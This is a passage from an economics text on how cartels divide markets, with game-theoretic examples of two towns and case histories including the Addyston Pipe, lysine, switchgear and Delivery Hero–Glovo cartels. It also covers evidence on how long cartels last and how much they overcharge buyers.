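Few cartels could probably carry out this punishment, because the firms would have to agree to sell at about a third of cost just after one of them had broken the agreement. The choice of punishment matters less when firms set quantities. Bond and Syropoulos show that very high trade costs make a division between two firms easy to sustain under any punishment at least as harsh as ordinary competition.

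Lommerud and Sørgard (2001), in *Trade Liberalization and Cartel Stability*, had already found that lower trade costs make collusion easier for price-setters and harder for quantity-setters. The effect also depends on the form of the cost. Schröder (2004), in *Cartel Stability and Economic Integration*, found that cutting a per-unit trade cost strengthens a price-setting cartel, as in the two towns, but cutting a fixed trade cost has no effect on it. A large enough cut in a trade cost charged as a percentage of value weakens both kinds of cartel.

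The outcome is less clear when the two firms' products differ. Ashournia, Hansen and Hansen (2008), in *Trade Liberalization and the Degree of Competition in International Duopoly*, concluded that for price-setters the surprise disappears as soon as buyers see any difference between the goods. But their formula for the invader's profit grows without limit as the goods become more alike, and no invader can earn more than a monopolist would. Akinbosoye, Bond and Syropoulos (2012), in *On the stability of multimarket collusion in price-setting supergames*, found that the surprise survives if the goods are very close substitutes and trade costs are high enough. That seems more plausible, and it fits the two towns. It also has some empirical support, since Agnosteva, Syropoulos and Yotov (2017) estimated from data on international cartels that higher trade costs weaken cartel discipline.

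### When the resident sees the invader coming

The analysis so far assumes that an invader surprises its rival for one period. That assumption is reasonable for goods that arrive by lorry, but a firm that must first open a branch or hire staff gives its rival time to prepare. Byford and Gans model this case. In their model, firms choose which markets to enter, observe each other's choices, and then set prices or quantities.

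If the southern firm sees the northern firm opening a shop, it can cut its price before the first sale. When the firms sell the same product and compete on price, the invader earns almost nothing, so even very impatient firms will stay at home. Fixing a price and sharing both towns would still need a discount factor of at least 0.5, because a firm can cut its price without warning. If the firms instead set quantities and have no transport cost, an invader earns 711 per period even when the resident is ready for it. Dividing the towns is then harder to sustain than sharing them, requiring a discount factor of at least 0.80 rather than 0.53.

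Byford and Gans give the example of two newspaper publishers on the Murray River in South Australia. When Waikerie began selling its paper and advertising space in Mannum, a town that Rural Press served, Rural Press sent it a draft letter warning that it might have to expand into areas it had not traditionally served if Waikerie continued to "attack in Mannum". Waikerie promptly left. The courts found an anticompetitive agreement and fined both publishers, but they would have had little evidence without the letter. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court declined to treat regional telephone companies' failure to enter each other's territories as a conspiracy in itself.

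Rural Press threatened a limited response. Threatening permanent retaliation is risky because an overzealous manager who doesn't know about the cartel may open a branch in the wrong town, and the firms would then lose their cartel profits forever over a mistake. Byford and Gans find that shorter punishments raise expected profits when such mistakes happen, but require firms to be more patient. A cartel of three or more firms can also leave retaliation to the victim, so that the others do not suffer. Retaliation in proportion to the invasion yields higher expected profits and a more stable cartel than an all-out fight between the two firms.

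### Meeting in more than one market

Multimarket contact means that the same firms compete with each other in several markets. Sørgard's lecture notes quote the economist Edwards, who suggested in 1955 that such contact "may blunt the edge of their competition". A plausible reason is that a firm that cheats in one market can suffer for it in all of them. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this reasoning holds.

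Threatening a price war in both towns does not help sustain collusion when the firms and the markets are all identical. Suppose our two firms fix a price of 60 and share the sales in both towns. A firm that cheats in one town gains 800 and then loses 800 per period. If cheating in one town would start a price war in both, the firm may as well cheat in both, gaining 1,600 and then losing 1,600 per period. The gain and the loss both double, so the critical discount factor is still 0.5.

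If the markets differ, firms can use deterrence they don't need in one to support collusion in another. Suppose the southern town also has a third, local firm, and every firm has a discount factor of 0.6. To collude in the south alone, the three firms would need a discount factor of at least 0.67.

1. The local firm won't cheat if it gets 40% of the southern profit of 1,600. That leaves 480 for each of the other two.
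2. Each of those two could gain 1,120 by undercutting in the south. The future loss there is worth only 720 to it today, which is 400 too little.
3. In the north, each could gain 800 by cheating, while the future loss is worth 1,200. That is 400 more than necessary.
4. If cheating in either town ends collusion in both, the total gain is 1,920 and the total loss is also 1,920. Collusion is just sustainable.

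Cost differences also have an effect that matters more for dividing markets. As Neubauer notes, Bernheim and Whinston show that when costs differ, multimarket contact lets firms develop "spheres of influence", areas that each leaves largely to the other. Suppose supplying the other firm's town costs an extra 10 per unit. If the firms share both towns equally at a price of 60, each wastes money on transport and earns 1,400, and the critical discount factor is 0.67. If each stays at home, it earns 1,600, and the arrangement is easier to sustain because the critical discount factor is only 0.57.

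A firm that sells only in the north has nothing to lose in the south, so only the risk to its northern profits keeps it from invading. If the northern firm had no territory of its own, the southern firm would have to give it a share of the south or fight it.

Bernheim and Whinston's result for identical markets assumes that what a firm earns in one market doesn't change how much it values profit in another. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, argues that taxes, managers' incentives and imperfect financial markets tend to make this assumption false. For a firm close to bankruptcy, for example, losing money in two towns at once may be more than twice as bad as losing it in one.

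William Evans and Ioannis Kessides tested the theory on US air fares in *Living by the "Golden Rule"* (1994). They followed the 1,000 largest routes between pairs of cities from 1984 to 1988 and measured how often the airlines on each route also met on other routes. They looked at changes on the same route over time to exclude the effects of permanent differences between routes, such as distance. Fares were higher where the airlines had more contact elsewhere. Evans and Kessides concluded that airlines avoid cutting fares on one route for fear of what their rivals might do on others. The results support the theory, but contact may have changed along with other things that affect fares, as when two airlines merged. High fares alone also cannot show whether the airlines discussed them.

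### Promises made in pairs

A division among many firms may consist of separate promises between pairs. Paul Belleflamme and Francis Bloch studied such promises in *Market Sharing Agreements and Collusive Networks* (2004). Each firm has a home market, and any two firms can promise to stay out of each other's. Each then has one fewer rival at home but gives up its profits in the other's market.

Suppose three firms each have a town like ours, set quantities, and can enter each other's towns at no cost. If all three sell everywhere, each earns 400 in every town, or 1,200 in total. If the first two promise to stay out of each other's towns, each shares its home with only the third firm and earns 711 there, plus 400 in the third town. Their profits fall to 1,111 each. The third firm, which made no promise, earns 1,822 because it faces less competition in two towns. But if all three pairs make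 promises, each firm has its own town to itself and earns 1,600.

Belleflamme and Bloch found that, when firms and markets are identical, stable agreements to stay out of each other's markets form complete groups, in which every member has an agreement with every other. A group must exceed some minimum size, because a firm that still faces many rivals at home gains little from an agreement. Firms usually make fewer agreements than is best for the industry, but more than is best for society.

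The model assumes that firms keep their promises while they are in force, and determines which promises they would want to make or end. In the example, no firm wants to end just one promise, since it would then earn 1,422 instead of 1,600. A firm that ended both at once would earn 1,822, at least until the other two responded, so the group still needs some threat of retaliation.

### Unequal firms, booms and newcomers

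Each firm has its own critical discount factor, and the division survives only if every firm is patient enough to meet its own. Suppose the south has twice as many buyers as the north and crossing the boundary costs nothing. The northern firm could gain 3,200 by invading but has only 1,600 per period to lose, so it needs a discount factor of at least 0.67, while the southern firm needs only 0.33. Byford and Gans conclude that a division is most stable when the shares are equal. If some markets are left over from an equal split, the firms can do better by competing in them than by giving them to one member.

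Unequal costs can make the agreement even harder to sustain. Suppose the northern firm can make each unit for 10 while the southern firm pays 20. The northern firm would earn 2,025 in its own town and could earn another 2,025 by invading the south. In a price war, it could charge just under 20 in both towns and earn 1,600 per period. It therefore needs a discount factor of 0.83 to respect the boundary, while the southern firm, which would earn nothing in a war, needs about 0.50. The cartel may have to give its most efficient member a larger territory to keep it from leaving.

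A firm's costs may also change from period to period in ways that only it can see. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (1998), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, studied cartels of such firms in which all members bear any punishment equally. If a cartel allowed low-cost firms to charge less, high-cost firms would be tempted to pretend that their costs were low. Patient firms often do best to charge the same price whatever their costs, even though the lowest-cost producer then doesn't always get the sale. Firms too impatient to sustain this may let a member with unusually low costs cut its price without punishment.

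Steady growth makes a division more stable, because a firm that starts a price war gives up larger profits later. If profits grow by 5% per period, the critical discount factor in the basic example falls from 0.50 to 0.48, and if they shrink by 10% it rises to 0.56.

A temporary boom has the opposite effect. In a model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner (1986), which Athey and colleagues describe, firms can see when demand is unusually high. Cheating is especially tempting then, so they lower the cartel price until cheating no longer pays. Suppose the number of buyers in both towns triples for one period and the discount factor is 0.7. An invader could gain 4,800, while the future profits at risk are worth about 3,730 today. If both firms cut their price to about 41 during the boom, invading no longer pays. Buyers may therefore pay less in a boom than in an ordinary month, even without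 a price war.

Barriers to entry help a cartel by keeping outsiders away and by making it more expensive for members to enter each other's markets. But a firm must be able to afford to retaliate, or its threat to do so isn't credible. Byford and Gans avoid this difficulty by assuming that even under full competition, profits would eventually repay the cost of entering. If a branch in the north would never pay for itself, the southern firm may defend its own town but is unlikely to invade the north in return.

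Where entry is easy, a price of 60 on a product that costs 20 to make will attract newcomers. The existing firms can fight a newcomer, which lowers their own profits, or bring it into the agreement. If they bring in a third firm as an equal partner, the critical discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and each firm's share of the profits falls, though that share may still be large enough to attract a fourth firm.

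## How have real cartels drawn and kept their boundaries?

Real cartels have a harder time dividing a market than the firms in the two-town example, where it is obvious which firm should have which town. Their members differ in size and disagree about who deserves what, and outsiders may be close enough to take their customers. Six American makers of cast-iron pipe faced all these problems in the 1890s. Their cartel is unusually well documented because a stenographer gave the government copies of its minutes and letters, apparently for money.

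### Reserved cities and a secret auction

The pipe makers sold mainly to cities, which needed pipe for water and gas and by law had to invite bids. Four southern companies already had an association, and in December 1894 they admitted two more, from Cincinnati and Louisville. According to the Sixth Circuit's 1898 appeal decision in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co*, the members reserved some cities for one company each. Atlanta went to the Anniston company, New Orleans to Chattanooga, and St. Louis to Howard-Harrison of Bessemer, Alabama. Elsewhere in the "pay" territory, which covered 36 states and territories, any member could sell but owed the association a "bonus" on every ton, usually between $1 and $4. In the "free" territory, mostly in the east, members sold as they liked and paid no bonus.

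The members shared the bonuses according to capacity. The smallest company, South Pittsburg, could make 15,000 tons a year, and the three largest 45,000 each. All six shared equally in the bonuses on the first 90,000 tons, or 15,000 tons each. South Pittsburg had then reached its capacity, so the other five shared the next 75,000 tons, which brought Anniston to its capacity of 30,000. The remaining four shared the next 40,000 tons, and the three largest shared the last 15,000. Each company thus received bonuses on tonnage equal to its capacity, however much it sold. A company that sold more than its share paid the others, as in the citric acid cartel a century later.

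By May 1895 prices had risen only in the reserved cities. The bonuses were probably too small. In the two-town example, a payment of 20 per unit deterred cheating when the margin was 40, but a bonus of $2 on a ton of pipe worth about $15 at the foundry left firms plenty of room to undercut each other.

From June 1895 the members therefore held an auction before each sale outside the reserved cities. A board fixed the price the customer would pay, and the member that offered the highest bonus won the right to supply at that price. In December 1895, for example, Howard-Harrison won an order for 519 pieces of pipe for Omaha at $23.40 a ton by offering a bonus of $8.

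To illustrate the auction with invented figures, suppose the board sets a price of $24 a ton, one member can deliver the pipe for $17, and its nearest rival can deliver it for $18. The rival wants the order only while the bonus is below $6. Above that, it does better to drop out and collect its share of the bonus, so the cheaper producer wins with a bonus slightly over $6. Unlike a fixed division of buyers, an auction of this kind gives each order to the member that can fill it most cheaply.

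Chattanooga followed this reasoning. In January 1896 it told its representative to bid only while an order would leave the company $13 to $14.75 a ton at the foundry, depending on the pipe, and otherwise to let the others have it. It described the bonuses its rivals were paying as "only money in our pockets". The bonuses had averaged $3.63 a ton in the second half of 1895 and had since reached $7 or $8. Chattanooga believed that some rivals were bidding so much that they lost money on the pipe and were counting on bonuses from other orders to make up the loss.

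### How St. Louis bought its pipe

The sale of 2,800 tons of pipe to St. Louis in February 1896 took the following course.

1. The association had reserved St. Louis for Howard-Harrison, so the members knew who would win and did not need an auction. They set the price at $24 a ton and the bonus at $6.50.
2. On 24 January, Howard-Harrison's vice-president wrote to the other members. He asked any company that had to bid without going to St. Louis to bid at least $27. He also asked who could send a representative, since "it will be necessary to have two outside bidders".
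3. On 4 February, Howard-Harrison bid $24, the Addyston company bid $24.37, and Dennis Long of Louisville bid $24.57. Nobody else bid.
4. The city gave the contract to Howard-Harrison as the lowest bidder. Howard-Harrison passed part of the order to a St. Louis foundry outside the association that had the same president.

The three bids were within 57 cents of each other, which may have looked like strong competition. In its opinion, available on vLex, the trial court said the higher bids "protected" the chosen bidder.

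St. Louis paid $67,200 at the bid price. Chattanooga could have delivered the same pipe at a profit for $17 to $18 a ton, or at most $50,400. Howard-Harrison kept $17.50 a ton, about what it might have received under competition, and paid the other $18,200 as a bonus into the common pool, from which it would get back only its share. Having the best city was therefore worth much less than it seemed, which presumably made the division easier for the others to accept.

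### Complaints from Chattanooga

The association employed an auditor to check that members paid. Twice a month he sent every company a statement of all reported shipments, the bonuses due and each member's balance. The members settled other questions by vote. Each had one vote and a motion needed five to pass, so any two companies could block a change.

The most serious recorded quarrel seems to have started over a member's high bid in its own reserved city, rather than over poaching. Anniston bid so high in Atlanta, which was reserved for it, that R. D. Wood, a Philadelphia company outside the association, underbid it despite the extra freight. Atlanta rejected all the bids as too high. Anniston won the second round by cutting its price by $1.25 a ton, but by then people in the city suspected a conspiracy. Chattanooga, which had often sold pipe in Atlanta, complained to Anniston that it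 could not explain to its old customers why it no longer offered them a reasonable price. It wanted to abolish reserved cities, including its own. Stigler expected that assigning buyers would make a cartel easy for the authorities to detect, and in Atlanta it also made the cartel visible to buyers.

The incident also shows how far the members could raise prices. They had only about 30% of the country's pipe-making capacity, but most of their rivals were in the east and had to pay $2 to $6 a ton more in freight to reach most of the pay territory. The members could therefore charge nearly that much above the competitive price without losing business to eastern companies. In free territory more than 500 miles from their foundries, they offered pipe for less than they charged in pay territory 300 miles nearer.

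The companies argued that they had only prevented "ruinous competition" and that their prices were reasonable. Judge William Howard Taft wrote that an agreement made only to restrain competition was void even if its prices were reasonable, and that the companies' prices were unreasonable. In 1899 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the companies and permanently banned the agreement, according to the encyclopedia entry *Addyston Pipe Company Case*.

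The six companies went back to competing only briefly, if at all. In 1899 they all joined a merger of twelve pipe makers with an estimated 75% of American capacity, according to a company profile on AEC Daily. Bittlingmayer (1984), in *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?*, argued that court rulings against cartels pushed many industries into mergers, which the authorities did not challenge until 1904. A merger prevents cheating but may raise costs, so firms may prefer a cartel unless it is banned. For example, members of a cartel that breaks down half the time will still prefer it to a merger if merging would cost them more than half of the monopoly profit.

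Bittlingmayer also took the complaint about ruinous competition more seriously than Taft did. He imagined two taxis with two seats each and three passengers, each willing to pay $7 to reach the airport. A trip costs a driver $6 however many people he carries. Competition pushes the fare down to $3, and one driver gives up. The other can then charge $7, which brings the first driver back, and the undercutting starts again. Some industries with high fixed costs may have a similar problem, and their cartels may be partly an attempt to solve it. This argument is a weak defence of the pipe makers, though, because Chattanooga could have made a profit at $18 in a city that paid $24.

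### Quotas for lysine

The lysine cartel divided tonnage instead of buyers. Lysine helps pigs and poultry grow, so the cartel's customers were feed manufacturers and, indirectly, farmers. The five producers that took part between 1992 and 1995 were ADM, the Japanese companies Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko, and the Korean companies Sewon and Cheil. ADM's president, James Randall, said at a meeting with a Japanese producer in April 1993 that "our competitors are our friends and our customers are our enemies" (quoted in Bernheim and Madsen).

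The producers bargained over their shares under threat from ADM, which had recently built a very large plant. According to the appeal court that later upheld his conviction, the ADM executive Michael Andreas warned Ajinomoto in 1993 that ADM could flood the market if they did not reach an agreement. In the theory of repeated games, a cartel needs a punishment that its members can afford to carry out, and spare capacity provides one. ADM's spare capacity also gave it the most to gain from cheating.

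The monthly scorecards and the rule that companies over their quota had to buy from those below it did not control prices well. Bernheim and Madsen, drawing on the European Commission's decision, found that European prices stayed well below the cartel's targets throughout 1993 and 1994. Members first blamed commodity traders and exchange rates, and later each other. Sewon accused Eurolysine, Ajinomoto's European affiliate, of selling to large customers at the old price just before announcing an increase. Eurolysine could then say it charged the agreed price, although its largest customers had already bought what they needed.

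The cartel responded by briefly suspending sales to push the price up. There is no sign that it punished Eurolysine. At their last meeting before the authorities exposed them, the members discussed dividing the European customers. If each customer had belonged to one producer, Eurolysine could not have used early discounts to win customers from Sewon. The members never got to try this, so the case suggests that they saw the advantage Stigler described, but it doesn't show that dividing customers would have worked.

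The cartel ended in June 1995, when the FBI searched ADM's offices. Mark Whitacre, an ADM executive, had been secretly recording the meetings for the FBI since 1992. ADM pleaded guilty the following year and paid $100 million for its part in the lysine and citric acid cartels.

### Europe for the Europeans, Japan for the Japanese

Gas-insulated switchgear is heavy equipment that controls the flow of electricity in a power grid, and its main buyers are electricity companies. In April 1988 the large European and Japanese manufacturers, among them ABB, Siemens, Alstom, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba, agreed to divide projects around the world. The European Commission described the arrangement in a January 2007 decision. The European and Japanese groups each had a joint quota that largely followed historical market shares, and each divided its quota among its members.

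The manufacturers also had an unwritten understanding that the Japanese companies would not sell in Europe and the Europeans would not sell in Japan. Contracts in Japan and in the European members' home countries did not count towards the quotas. When the Europeans allocated a project elsewhere in Europe, they reported it to the Japanese group and counted it against the European quota. The Japanese companies thus got a larger share of projects in other parts of the world in return for staying out of Europe.

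The members prepared sham bids for the projects they allocated, much as the pipe makers had. If they could not agree on a winner, they could set a minimum price and compete above it, which limited the damage from a dispute. They also used code names and encrypted messages. The cartel survived without two of its largest members, Siemens and Hitachi, which both left around the turn of the century and came back in 2002.

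ABB reported the cartel in March 2004 under the EU's leniency programme, which rewards members who come forward, and the Commission searched the other companies two months later. It fined them a total of about €750 million but did not fine ABB.

The Japanese companies argued in court that technical and commercial barriers already kept them out of Europe, so the understanding had changed nothing. In the two-town example, this argument would hold if delivery to the other town cost 40 or more per unit. The EU courts rejected it, reasoning that the Europeans would hardly have reported their projects and counted them against their own quota unless they regarded the Japanese as potential competitors. That seems right, because a firm has little reason to compensate a rival for staying out of a market the rival cannot enter.

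The cartel lasted 16 years across a great distance, which fits poorly with the model in which transport costs weaken a price-setting cartel. It fits better with the models in which firms set quantities or can threaten a harsher punishment, although a single cartel cannot settle the question. The members also met on projects all over the world, so a company that entered Europe or Japan risked losing much more than its home market.

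### A shareholder as the watchman

Delivery Hero and Glovo divided countries instead of individual contracts. Their agreement affected customers who ordered meals, the restaurants that supplied them, and the companies' own employees. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025), the companies began limiting hiring in July 2018 and exchanging information that September, but did not start sharing markets until January 2020.

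In between, they disagreed about where each should expand, and they exchanged much less information during 2019. Glovo then accepted Delivery Hero's principle that the two should stop competing in Europe. They removed the remaining overlaps by buying and selling businesses. The summary contains no formula for the shares and no reference to compensation, and the companies may not have needed either. When a food delivery company enters a country, it has to advertise, sign up restaurants and find riders, so its rival will notice within days. Byford and Gans predicted that such divisions would be easy to sustain.

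Delivery Hero also bought a stake in Glovo, initially 16% according to Taylor Wessing's *Two firsts for the EU Commission* (2025), and later increased it. The Commission's press release, reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, says the stake gave Delivery Hero access to confidential information and influence over Glovo's decisions.

A stake also changes the incentive to invade. Suppose the northern firm in the two-town example owns 16% of the southern one. It earns 1,600 at home and receives 256 of its rival's profit, or 1,856 in total. If it invaded, it would gain the southern firm's 1,600 in sales but lose the 256, a net gain of 1,344. Its critical discount factor therefore falls from 0.50 to 1,344/(1,344 + 1,856) = 0.42. The southern firm owns no part of the northern one and still needs 0.50. A division lasts only if both firms respect it, so the stake alone does not make this one more stable.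 Influence over Glovo's decisions probably mattered more than this change in incentive.

Like the pipe makers, the two ended up as one company. Delivery Hero took over Glovo in July 2022, around the time of the Commission's first inspections. Information from a national competition authority and an anonymous whistleblower had led to the inquiry. Both companies admitted taking part, which reduced their fines by 10%, to €223.3 million for Delivery Hero and €105.7 million for Glovo.

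### How long do cartels last?

The market division between Delivery Hero and Glovo lasted two and a half years, and the switchgear cartel lasted 16. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed earlier research and found a similarly wide range. The average was about five years, but many cartels collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. Cheating broke up some of them, but more often the cause was new competitors or members who could not agree on how to adapt when conditions changed.

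In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that competition authorities had prosecuted. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a cartel that has survived so far is to end at each point in time. They distinguished between cartels that the authorities ended and those that died a "natural death" through cheating, disagreement or new entry. Four of their results bear on the theory:

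- Cartels with a plan for compensating members when sales differed from the agreed shares were less likely to break up, as Harrington and Skrzypacz would expect.
- Changes in the members' own discount rates affected how long a cartel lasted, but market interest rates did not. Patience therefore seems to matter, but the general interest rate is a poor measure of it.
- Cartels that punished suspected cheating were more likely to die a natural death. Punishment may have made quarrels worse, or cartels that were already failing may have had more cheating to punish.
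- Cartels became more likely to end after competition authorities expanded their leniency programmes.

Cheating is also common in cartels that keep working. Bernheim and Madsen cite a survey by Marshall and colleagues (2013) of 22 European Commission rulings from 2000 to 2005. Nine of the cartels had frequent bargaining problems and cheating throughout their lives, and only six ran smoothly. The Sugar Institute, an American cartel of the 1920s, seems to have remained effective despite a good deal of cheating. When members found a way around its rules, such as a hidden rebate, the cartel banned the practice, and the offenders apologised and then looked for another way. The other members generally did not retaliate as long as an offender stopped when caught.

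Not every cartel can be so tolerant. In the second half of its existence, the citric acid cartel held special meetings about one member, Jungbunzlauer, which the others suspected of undercutting them. By May 1995 the cartel was "in total disarray", and the authorities uncovered it within a month. It might have collapsed without their intervention, but researchers who record only the official ending would credit the authorities.

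Almost all of these figures come from cartels that were caught, and it is hard to know how the others differ. If Stigler was right that stable cartels tend to stay hidden, the record makes collusion look weaker than it is. Bernheim and Madsen suspect the opposite bias, since a cartel that hardly raises prices may never attract an investigation. Both could be right, and the record may leave out the most and least successful cartels in unknown proportions.

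A cartel's duration also affects whether it enters the sample. Suppose every cartel has a 10% chance of being discovered each year. A cartel that would break up on its own after one year has a 10% chance of discovery, while one that would last ten years has a 65% chance, so long-lived cartels are overrepresented. But discovery also cuts cartels short, so one that the authorities discover in its sixth year might otherwise have lasted twenty.

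In *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991), Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard used the starting and ending dates of 184 American cases to estimate that a cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of getting caught in a given year. This estimate applies only to cartels that are eventually caught, because the dates of known cases contain no information about cartels that nobody ever finds.

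Researchers can avoid this problem by studying places where cartels were legal. Finland kept a register of them for decades after the Second World War. In *Cartels Uncovered* (2018), Ari Hyytinen, Frode Steen and Otto Toivanen used the register to study Finnish manufacturing from 1951 to 1990. The register was incomplete, so they used a statistical model to estimate how likely each industry was to have had a cartel in the years with no information. They concluded that cartels tended to last once formed, and that almost every industry had one by the end of the period.

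*An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (2019), by the same economists, examines the contracts of 109 of these cartels. Cartels with many members tended to agree on prices, while those selling uniform products tended to allocate markets. That fits the theory, since cheating is most tempting when products are identical and easiest to detect when markets are allocated. Legal cartels could put their agreements in writing and did not have to fear that a member would report them to the police, so they may well have lasted longer than secret ones. Even so, the Finnish evidence makes it hard to believe that most cartels soon collapse because their members cheat.

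## What do the divided buyers lose, and how can they fight back?

In the two-town example, each firm gains 1,600 per period from the division, but the buyers in its town lose 2,400. At the competitive price of 20, they buy 80 units. The most eager buyer would have paid almost 100 and the last one just over 20, so they gain an average of 40 per unit, and consumer surplus is 80 × 40 = 3,200. At a price of 60, they buy only 40 units and gain an average of 20 on each, so consumer surplus falls to 800.

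Suppose each buyer wants one unit. Forty people still buy and pay 40 more each, so 1,600 passes from them to the seller. The other forty, who value the product at between 20 and 60, now go without. Someone who would have paid 59 loses 39, and someone who would have paid 21 loses 1. Together these forty buyers lose 800 that nobody receives, which economists call a deadweight loss.

Buyers may also get a worse product, because a seller without a rival can become careless. If late deliveries make the product worth 10 less to everyone while the price stays at 60, only 30 people buy and consumer surplus falls from 800 to 450. Price records would not show this further loss. Lost innovation is even harder to measure, because nobody knows what the firms would have invented if they had competed.

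Courts and economists usually measure the harm by the overcharge, which is the cartel price minus the competitive price, expressed as a percentage of either price. In the two towns, the overcharge is 200% of the competitive price but 67% of the cartel price. The percentages below use the competitive price unless stated otherwise.

US sentencing guidelines start from a fine of 20% of the sales the cartel affected. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015) explain in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?* that half of this represents an assumed overcharge of 10% and the other half represents further harm, including harm to people who do not buy at the higher price. The table applies the rule to one town for one period.

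| Cartel price | Overcharge | Extra paid by those who still buy | Loss to those priced out | 20% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 15% | 231 | 4.5 | 354 |
| 25 | 25% | 375 | 12.5 | 375 |
| 30 | 50% | 700 | 50 | 420 |
| 60 | 200% | 1,600 | 800 | 480 |

When the overcharge is small, the people priced out lose very little, because they were barely willing to pay the old price. Their loss grows with the square of the price increase, and at 60 it is half as large as the extra payments. Harm to these buyers alone therefore cannot justify doubling the fine for a small overcharge. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2014), which favours strong enforcement, defended the doubling partly on the grounds that firms outside a cartel can raise their prices too, and that courts calculate fines without interest or inflation, often many years after the overcharge.

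### How much do real cartels overcharge?

John Connor, an economist at Purdue University, has spent two decades collecting published estimates of cartel overcharges, and most later studies use his data. Boyer and Kotchoni analyzed 1,119 cartel episodes from his collection and found a median overcharge of 23% and a mean of 45.5%. The mean is much higher because a few estimates are enormous. About 1% exceed 400%, and the largest is 1,800%.

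Boyer and Kotchoni doubted many of these numbers. About a third of the episodes involved no formal proof or admission of guilt, and some researchers had compared the cartel's price with its costs. Suppose a product costs 100 to make and firms would charge 120 under ordinary, imperfect competition. A cartel that raises the price to 132 has overcharged by 10%, but a researcher who assumes that competition would have driven the price down to cost will report 32%.

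To correct for such errors, they went through four steps.

1. They set aside estimates above 49%, where the data seemed less reliable, and adjusted statistically for leaving them out. This left 782 estimates above zero.
2. They measured how the size of an estimate varied with features of the cartel, such as its duration and location, and with features of the study, such as its method and where it appeared.
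3. They removed the part that went with the features of the study, since these cannot affect what a cartel really charged.
4. They used what remained to predict an overcharge for every cartel in the collection, including those they had set aside, but left estimates of zero unchanged.

The corrected median was 16.01% and the mean 15.47%. These figures are probably a better guide to a typical cartel than the raw mean, but the correction can hide cartels that really did charge very high prices. It cut the average overcharge for episodes with estimates above 49% from 136% to 17%. Boyer and Kotchoni do not claim that all the high estimates were wrong. Their final model explains only 6% of the variation between cartels, so the corrected figures would look similar even if the true overcharges were not.

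Connor's own median overcharge has hardly changed. Padilla, Andreu and colleagues report in *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* that the median in his 2024 edition is 25% for 709 cartels, and 21% for 2000 to 2019. They are consultants who give expert evidence in damages cases, and they argue that courts are too quick to dismiss small overcharges. They cite a cleaned version of Connor's data, prepared for the European Commission, with a median of 18%. About 23% of the cartels overcharged by less than 10%, and 7% had no measurable effect on prices.

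Padilla and colleagues add that other economists who removed biases found medians of 16% to 18%. The 16% is Boyer and Kotchoni's, and the 18% comes from Florian Smuda's 2014 study of European cartels. But Haucap, Karacuka and Inke (2025) say in *An Empirical Inquiry into Cartel Overcharges and Cartel Fines* that Smuda's figure is a percentage of the selling price. As a percentage of the competitive price, it would be about 22%, close to Connor's. Estimates for a typical cartel thus fall in a fairly narrow range, from about 16% to 25%, and most of the controversy concerns the extremes.

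None of these studies gives a separate figure for market-allocation cartels. Boyer and Kotchoni record whether a cartel rigged bids, but not whether it divided customers or territories. Many cartels, like the switchgear makers, combined these practices or also fixed prices, so it would be hard to assign each to one type. The nearest category is bid rigging. Cartels that rigged bids were more likely than others to raise the price at all, but less likely to raise it by more than 49%.

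Haucap and colleagues report separately on "pay-for-delay" deals, in which the maker of a patented drug pays a rival to postpone selling a cheaper copy. These deals resemble market allocation because one firm stays out of the market and the other shares the profit with it. The average overcharge was 781%, but a few extreme cases probably account for much of that. Neither this figure nor the 200% in the two-town example is a reliable estimate for market division in general.

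### One bar course for Georgia

In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia*, the price of the bar review course rose from $150 to over $400 when HBJ left Georgia to BRG. If $150 was the competitive price, buyers were overcharged by more than $250, or 167%.

That estimate may be too high. HBJ had only entered Georgia in 1976, according to the opinion on FindLaw, and in the intense competition that followed, the firms may have charged less than they could have sustained. Any estimate that treats the pre-cartel price as the competitive price can have this problem. Boyer and Kotchoni found that such estimates were roughly 30% larger than those from econometric models, which try to allow for other influences on prices. Reducing 167% accordingly would still leave an overcharge well over 100%.

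Under the revenue-sharing formula, HBJ received $120 of each $400 fee without teaching anyone in Georgia, and BRG kept $280. BRG could have lost almost half its students and still taken in as much as it had at $150.

The higher price probably drove away few students. A law graduate who wants to practise in Georgia has to pass the bar exam, and a course that costs $250 more is still cheap compared with failing. Most of the loss was therefore probably the extra money students paid the two companies. Students also lost the choice between two courses, and BRG had less reason to improve the one that remained.

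The agreement also kept out the company best placed to bring prices down. HBJ was the country's largest provider of bar courses and already had materials, lecturers and a well-known name. It promised not to own, manage, invest in or otherwise take part in any business preparing candidates for the Georgia exam, so it could not return through a partner.

### Two treatments, two providers

Cancer patients in Southwest Florida lost choices that a price comparison would not show. Florida Cancer Specialists left radiation to a competitor, which JD Supra, a legal news service, identifies as 21st Century Oncology. Many patients need both radiation and other cancer treatment, and a practice that offers both can plan them together. The U.S. Department of Justice said the conspiracy limited "valuable integrated care options and choices" for patients.

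The Department's public statement gives no prices, so it cannot be used to estimate the overcharge. In the United States, insurers and public programmes pay much of the cost of cancer care, and a patient may never learn what a treatment cost. Under the agreement, an insurer may pay more, while the patient has to deal with two practices or travel further for a second opinion. Neither could easily have noticed the agreement, since a doctor who refers a patient elsewhere for radiation looks like any specialist who sticks to his own field.

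Prosecutors filed the charge in April 2020, more than three years after the conspiracy ended. It was their first antitrust charge against a healthcare provider in 25 years. They agreed to defer the prosecution if Florida Cancer Specialists paid the $100 million penalty, cooperated with the investigation and maintained a programme to prevent further violations. The group also agreed to pay $20 million to settle claims by the state of Florida, according to The Volkov Law Group's *Cancer Treatment Center Agrees to DPA and $100 Million Penalty*. Its former president, William Harwin, later pleaded guilty to the same conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Doctor Pleads Guilty to Role in Antitrust Conspiracy*.

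### Making a large order

The students and patients were in a weak position partly because each bought so little. Stigler expected collusion to work better against small buyers, since secret discounts go mostly to large ones.

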